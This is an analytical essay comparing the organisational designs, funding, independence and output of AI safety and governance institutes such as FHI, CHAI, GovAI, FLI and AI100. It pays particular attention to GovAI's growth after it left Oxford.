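Crary (2024), a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, objected that longtermists' funders were rushing to build the technology they called a threat to humanity. This is a fair description of several donors. Musk invested in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in which Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried's companies put about $500 million into Anthropic the following year.

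Open Philanthropy also had direct ties to AI companies. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025. Karnofsky, who helped decide which institutes had the money to study AI companies, was thus close to the founders of one.

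These investments didn't always determine what donors said in public. In 2023, Tallinn signed FLI's call for a pause, although a pause could have hurt a company he had invested in. Musk signed too, but a pause might have helped him catch up with OpenAI.

Many researchers also moved to companies. Dafoe left for DeepMind in 2021, as GovAI was becoming independent. Ghahramani became Uber's chief scientist in 2017, the year after CFI opened, and later joined Google. Such moves gave the institutes contacts who could act on their research, but also gave researchers who hoped for similar jobs a reason to soften their criticism of potential employers. The same concern applies to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which staff at several AI companies helped write, although the paper did consider requiring licences.

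FLI and AI Now made the strongest demands of companies after their funding changed. Google and Microsoft had helped to fund AI Now in its early years and employed its founders, Whittaker at Google and Crawford at Microsoft. Independence from company money may have made both organisations bolder, but both had other reasons to change.

Two clear reports of pressure involve companies rather than charitable donors. In 2019 Whittaker, who had helped organise a staff walkout at Google, said the company had told her to give up her work at AI Now if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating against her, and she left that summer. In October 2023 Helen Toner, an adviser to GovAI and a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman complained to her that it could harm the company. The board dismissed him in November for what it called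 a lack of candour, but he returned within five days and Toner lost her seat. Both women held positions at the companies they criticised, which left them more exposed than a researcher who risked losing only a grant.

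## Which organisational designs produced useful work?

The companies that Whittaker and Toner criticised could push them out. A university or donor can similarly stop an institute's work, depending partly on how its founders set it up. Founders used five main designs, and none did best at everything. CHAI, a laboratory led by tenured computer scientists, produced the most sustained technical research. GovAI produced the most governance research after it left Oxford and became a non-profit. FHI found more new subjects than either, but its host university could stop it from hiring. FLI can act fastest, while AI100 has the most secure future and the least visible effect on policy.

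### How the five designs work

FHI ran on temporary funding inside a faculty of philosophy. Bostrom looked for very clever people who could work without an established method, and he tried to protect them from other duties. They did not have to teach, and Ough reports that the pressure to publish in the usual academic ways eased over time. They chose many of their subjects in conversation, and Sandberg says there were very few planning meetings. A 2006 progress report called the agenda "opportunistic", because FHI would take up the questions that it could analyse and whose answers would help humanity most.

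FHI's researchers therefore had great freedom over what they studied but little control over the institute. From 2022 they could not update its website. Having a rich donor did not help much. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the request was badly received. FHI reached governments mainly through its researchers' reputations. Parliament invited at least eight of them to speak, and several junior researchers spent time working in government. CSER began in much the same way at Cambridge, funded by a founder's gift and short grants. It has survived, but most of the posts it advertises are still temporary.

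CHAI's senior members already had permanent jobs when it opened, so losing a grant would shrink the centre without ending their careers. Many of its researchers are doctoral students, who leave after about five years for other universities or companies. The professors set the agenda, which helps explain why so much of the work builds on assistance games. CHAI reaches governments largely through Russell, who testified to the US Senate in July 2023.

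GovAI can now hire whom it likes, and it trains many of its own recruits. Newcomers can start on a three-month fellowship and move to a one-year post as a research scholar, and some stay on. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on computing power, arrived as a fellow with limited experience. According to GovAI (2024), he was a leading figure in the field within two years. He then left to run a team at RAND, a US research organisation.

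GovAI chooses many of its subjects based on what officials and companies have to decide next. After 16 companies promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, its researchers commented on some of the drafts and held a conference on the frameworks with Britain's AI Security Institute for about 100 people. GovAI also lends staff to the British government and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its most direct known influence on a government policy came through Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. His role is much better evidence of influence than a citation, although many other people also shaped the code.

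The Future of Life Institute (FLI) can pay researchers elsewhere while its own staff campaign. Its *FLI 2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes a policy team that does both research and advocacy. FLI's leaders can take a position without first persuading a faculty or a peer reviewer. They published their letter calling for a pause eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and few universities could have agreed on a text in that time.

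AI100 has no permanent research staff. A standing committee appoints a panel every five years, and the members keep their usual jobs while they write the report. This arrangement costs little and brings in people no institute could afford to employ. But the panel disbands after the report, so nobody has the job of helping officials apply its advice.

| Design | Technical output | Governance output | Speed | Survival | Independence |
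|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-money centre (FHI, early CSER) | Medium: TruthfulQA, interruptible agents | High: Dafoe's agenda, malicious-use report | Low: 308 emails to receive one small grant | Low: FHI closed; CSER still insecure | Medium: free choice of subjects, but the host controlled hiring |
| Tenured laboratory (CHAI) | High: ten years of work on assistance games | Low: mainly Russell's own policy work | Medium: nine years from theory to first large test | High: Berkeley pays the professors | Medium: secure jobs, but one dominant funder |
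| Research non-profit (GovAI after 2021) | Low: mostly policy research | High: frontier regulation, EU code | High: proposed compute test before the US and EU set thresholds | Medium: growing, but relies on few donors | Medium: no host, but close ties to one funder and to companies |
| Campaigning grantmaker (FLI) | Medium: paid others to do it | Medium: binding EU rules survived; no pause | High: letter within eight days | High: gift worth $665 million in 2021 | High: no host and little need for new donors |
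| Standing committee (AI100) | None: reviews others' work | Low: general advice | Low: one report every five years | High: permanent endowment | High: endowed, though AI researchers assess their own field |

Some of these strengths are hard to combine. AI100 is durable partly because it has few people to pay, but having few people also limits what it can do between reports. CHAI's professors can spend ten years on one theory because nobody can easily move them to a more urgent subject. GovAI can change subject within months, but few of its researchers would have the time to develop a theory like CHAI's.

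The technical ratings also don't count what people did after they left. Ough notes that Jan Leike worked at FHI before he helped create RLHF, the training method that most leading companies adopted. The method isn't FHI's work, but FHI employed Leike when few places paid anyone to work on alignment.

### What happened when GovAI left Oxford

GovAI, FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 while the rest of the institute stayed, which is the closest thing to an experiment in organisational design. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. The immediate cause was DeepMind's offer of a senior job to Dafoe. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as a university centre depended on him. Both explanations may be right, since the group had already considered becoming a non-profit to reduce its paperwork. Leaving was also easier for GovAI than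 it would have been for the rest of FHI, because most of GovAI's members worked outside Oxford.

The table below gives GovAI's own figures. The counts of papers leave out blog posts, opinion articles and replies to government consultations.

| Year | Status | People | Spending | Papers and reports | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Part of FHI | 7 core researchers | Not published | 10 | Not stated |
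| 2020 | Part of FHI | 9 core researchers | Not published | 17 | Not stated |
| 2021 | Left Oxford | Not stated | Not published; raised $3.8m | 24 | Not stated |
| 2023 | Run through another charity | About 20 staff by the end of the year | $3.9m | 37 in 15 months | 24 |
| 2024 | Became fully independent | 30 staff | $6.1m | More than ever before, according to GovAI | 36 |
| 2025 | Independent | 40 staff, with a research team of 17 | $11.9m | 28 | 81 |

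The move did no obvious damage to the research. Ben Garfinkel, who took over from Dafoe as acting director, reported 24 papers for 2021, up from 17 the year before. The real rise was smaller, because at least three of the 24 had already appeared in that earlier year's list as forthcoming. Garfinkel also said that leaving had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and running programmes.

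GovAI did not clearly become more productive per researcher. In 2020, it listed 17 papers and reports from nine core researchers, or about 1.9 each. In 2025, its research team grew from 11 to 17, an average of 14, and it listed 28 papers, or 2.0 each. The comparison is rough because outside co-authors and visiting scholars wrote parts of many of these papers, but it suggests that independence allowed GovAI to employ more people rather than making each of them write more.

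The number of papers also did not keep up with spending. GovAI listed 37 papers for the 15 months to March 2024, or about 30 a year. That rate is slightly higher than in 2025, when GovAI spent three times as much as in 2023. GovAI may have drawn up the lists differently, and a count does not measure quality. Much of the new money also went on things other than papers. GovAI (2026) reports that about 60% of spending in 2025 went on staff, including fellows, and about 20% on premises and equipment, including fitting out a new London office.

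The research also became more practical. In 2020 GovAI's list included papers on women's suffrage and international peace, and on how states threaten and reassure each other. By 2025 nearly everything was about AI, and much of it addressed a decision that a government or company faced. In one report, Luca Righetti examined what a laboratory test of an AI model's biological knowledge implies about the risk of an attack. In one scenario, AI helps with planning an attack and also raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding an expected 12,000 deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar central estimates,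 but all were very uncertain.

GovAI's record in placing people is harder to compare with the years before 2021. Several of its 21 affiliates in 2020 already worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, so the group had good connections before it left. It now records careers more systematically, and says that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. If that rate holds for the 81 fellows of 2025, the programme will have supplied about 49 people. (The director's note in the same report gives 74 fellows, which would mean about 44.)

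Some of these people would have found such jobs anyway. GovAI had 18,000 applications in 2025 and accepted fewer than one in 200, so its fellows were already exceptional when they arrived. Former fellows who were surveyed estimated, on average, that the three months had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50% (GovAI, 2025). These self-reported estimates are weak evidence, but GovAI now has enough applicants to compare its fellows with people it nearly accepted.

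### Was it independence or the boom?

ChatGPT came out about a year and a half after GovAI left Oxford, and interest in AI governance then grew greatly. Applications for GovAI's fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024. Leaving Oxford cannot explain a 14-fold rise three years later. Governments were setting up new AI bodies, companies were hiring policy staff, and donors had more reason to pay for training.

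But some growth came before the boom. The fellowship began with four people and had 12 in 2022, most of whom must have applied before ChatGPT was released. GovAI had also raised its $3.8 million in 2021. This early growth was modest, but it would have been very difficult inside Oxford, where the freeze on hiring and fundraising had already begun.

GovAI left the faculty and grew from nine core researchers in 2020 to 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025. The rest of FHI stayed, and FHI went from about 40 staff in 2019 to none by the end of April 2024. The two had shared an employer, a main funder and many ideas, but they worked on different subjects. Governments suddenly wanted help with GovAI's, which may explain some of the difference. The faculty had also frozen hiring, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of leaving a university in general. CHAI and CFI stayed in their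 universities and survived.

Independence from a university does not guarantee growth either. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American non-profit that started in 2011, never had a university host. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* records that its core team peaked at five people in 2021 and 2022. By the end of 2024 only its director was left, after its co-founder took a job at the US Department of Homeland Security. The boom that helped GovAI did not prevent GCRI's decline, so GovAI must have had other advantages, probably including its subject, its Oxford reputation and its donors.

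GovAI became only partly independent in 2021. At first another charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, employed its staff and handled its accounts. Effective Ventures later provided these services, and GovAI did not finish separating from it until 2024. GovAI's operations team more than doubled that year, partly to take over the work. Overheads had already cost $1.1 million in 2023, 28% of all spending. GovAI therefore still had the kind of administration that had frustrated FHI, but the administrators now worked for GovAI and shared its priorities.

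GovAI remained dependent on its funders. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, by July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy provided almost four-fifths of the money from these three sources. In 2024 GovAI expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its costs for the next two years. GovAI's advisory board at the time included Dafoe, who worked at DeepMind, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Both left when GovAI formed a full board of directors later that year.

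The most likely explanation is that leaving allowed GovAI to grow, and the boom then gave it the applicants, money and audience to grow quickly. If it had stayed under the freeze, its team would have been shrinking when interest surged in 2023. It would probably have remained a good small research group if it had left but ChatGPT had never appeared.

### What studies of science suggest

Research on scientists in general helps explain some of these patterns, though none of it covers these institutes. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (2016), by Lindell Bromham and colleagues, analysed 18,476 proposals to an Australian government programme over five years, scoring each by how many fields it combined and how distant those fields were from each other. More interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win grants, even after controlling for the number of collaborators,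 the main field and the type of university. The study could not determine whether reviewers were biased or the proposals were weaker.

This fits the institutes' early funding. FHI, CSER, CHAI and GovAI started mainly with money from philanthropists, who could ignore disciplinary boundaries. CFI won its funding in an open competition, but the Leverhulme Trust, which ran it, had asked for disruptive ideas.

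The disadvantage may fade with time. Ye Sun and colleagues (2021) studied 44,419 grants from British research councils between 2006 and 2018, and compared interdisciplinary researchers with similar specialists. The interdisciplinary researchers published papers with less impact at first, but won more funding in the long run. That supports Sandberg's advice that a grant's length matters more than its size. But the study covered only people who had won at least one grant, so it doesn't show what happened to those who gave up.

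Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko (2017) found a similar trade-off when they studied almost 900 scientists at research centres and their 32,000 articles. Scientists who combined more fields published fewer papers but received more citations. A university that judges researchers by counting papers, as Oxford's philosophers partly did, may undervalue the people it hired to cross disciplines.

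Team size matters too. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They used a measure of disruption, which asks whether later authors cite a paper instead of the older work it built on, or together with it:

D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n₁ is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, n₂ the number that cite both it and its sources, and n₃ the number that cite only the sources. If these are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4, and the paper has largely replaced earlier work. If they are 10, 70 and 20, D is −0.6, and the paper has mostly developed earlier work. Small teams tended to score higher than large ones. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it is not simply due to original people preferring small groups. The measure can be misleading when databases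 omit some of a paper's references.

FHI's best concepts came from very small teams. Sandberg lists the unilateralist's curse among them, from a paper he wrote with Bostrom and one other philosopher. Suppose that each of ten laboratories could publish the recipe for a dangerous virus, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that this would be safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and one is enough to release the recipe. The three concluded that people in this position should defer to the group or set up institutions to coordinate their decisions.

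The big governance reports were a different kind of work. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had 59 authors, including three GovAI researchers and six affiliates. It mostly adapted practices from other industries, so it might well look unoriginal by Wu and colleagues' measure, but it was closer to what a government could use. FHI's design suited original research and GovAI's suits governance reports, so ranking them on only one kind of work would be a mistake.

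Some evidence also supports FHI's crowded offices and whiteboards. Yiling Lin, Carl Frey and Lingfei Wu (2023) examined 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications and found that dispersed teams were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place. Frey had worked in the Oxford programme connected with FHI. The result is a correlation, and teams may choose to work remotely when a project needs routine tasks rather than new ideas. But it gives reason to doubt that a network of part-time affiliates can fully replace a shared building.

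### How far to trust the comparison

Five designs and fewer than ten institutes are far too few for statistics. Four of the five ratings are each based on a single institute, so nobody can separate the effect of a standing committee, for example, from the effects of AI100's other features. A second laboratory like CHAI with weaker leadership might have produced very little.

The founders also chose their designs, so the high ratings for CHAI's technical work and FHI's new subjects may reflect the people more than the structure. Russell was a famous computer scientist before CHAI existed, and he would probably have done good work at any university that employed him. Bostrom could attract unusual people to a windowless office on short contracts, which most directors could not. If another philosopher copied FHI's rules exactly, the department might have insecure jobs and no great ideas.

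The institutes' budgets differed widely. In 2025 GovAI spent about five times what CHAI's largest known grant provided each year, and the gift FLI received in 2021 was far larger than either. Comparisons of total output therefore partly reflect differences in funding, while output per dollar is hard to calculate because of shared authors and hidden salaries.

Survivorship bias makes every design look better than it is. Institutes that attracted money left reports, websites and grateful former staff, but many academics may have proposed a similar centre, never found a donor and left almost no record. FHI might have ended the same way if James Martin had not taken an interest. The soft-money design probably fails more often than one would guess from FHI and CSER, because most of its failures would have happened before anyone outside the university noticed.

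A new programme at Oxford offers a better test of how much the host matters. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a four-year grant with which Open Philanthropy resumed funding the university, this time through the Oxford Martin School. The university, funder and general subject are the same as before, but the new host exists to support interdisciplinary research. If the programme can hire and spend normally until 2029, the trouble at FHI probably lay with one faculty and one institute. Similar delays would strengthen the case for GovAI's decision to leave the university altogether.
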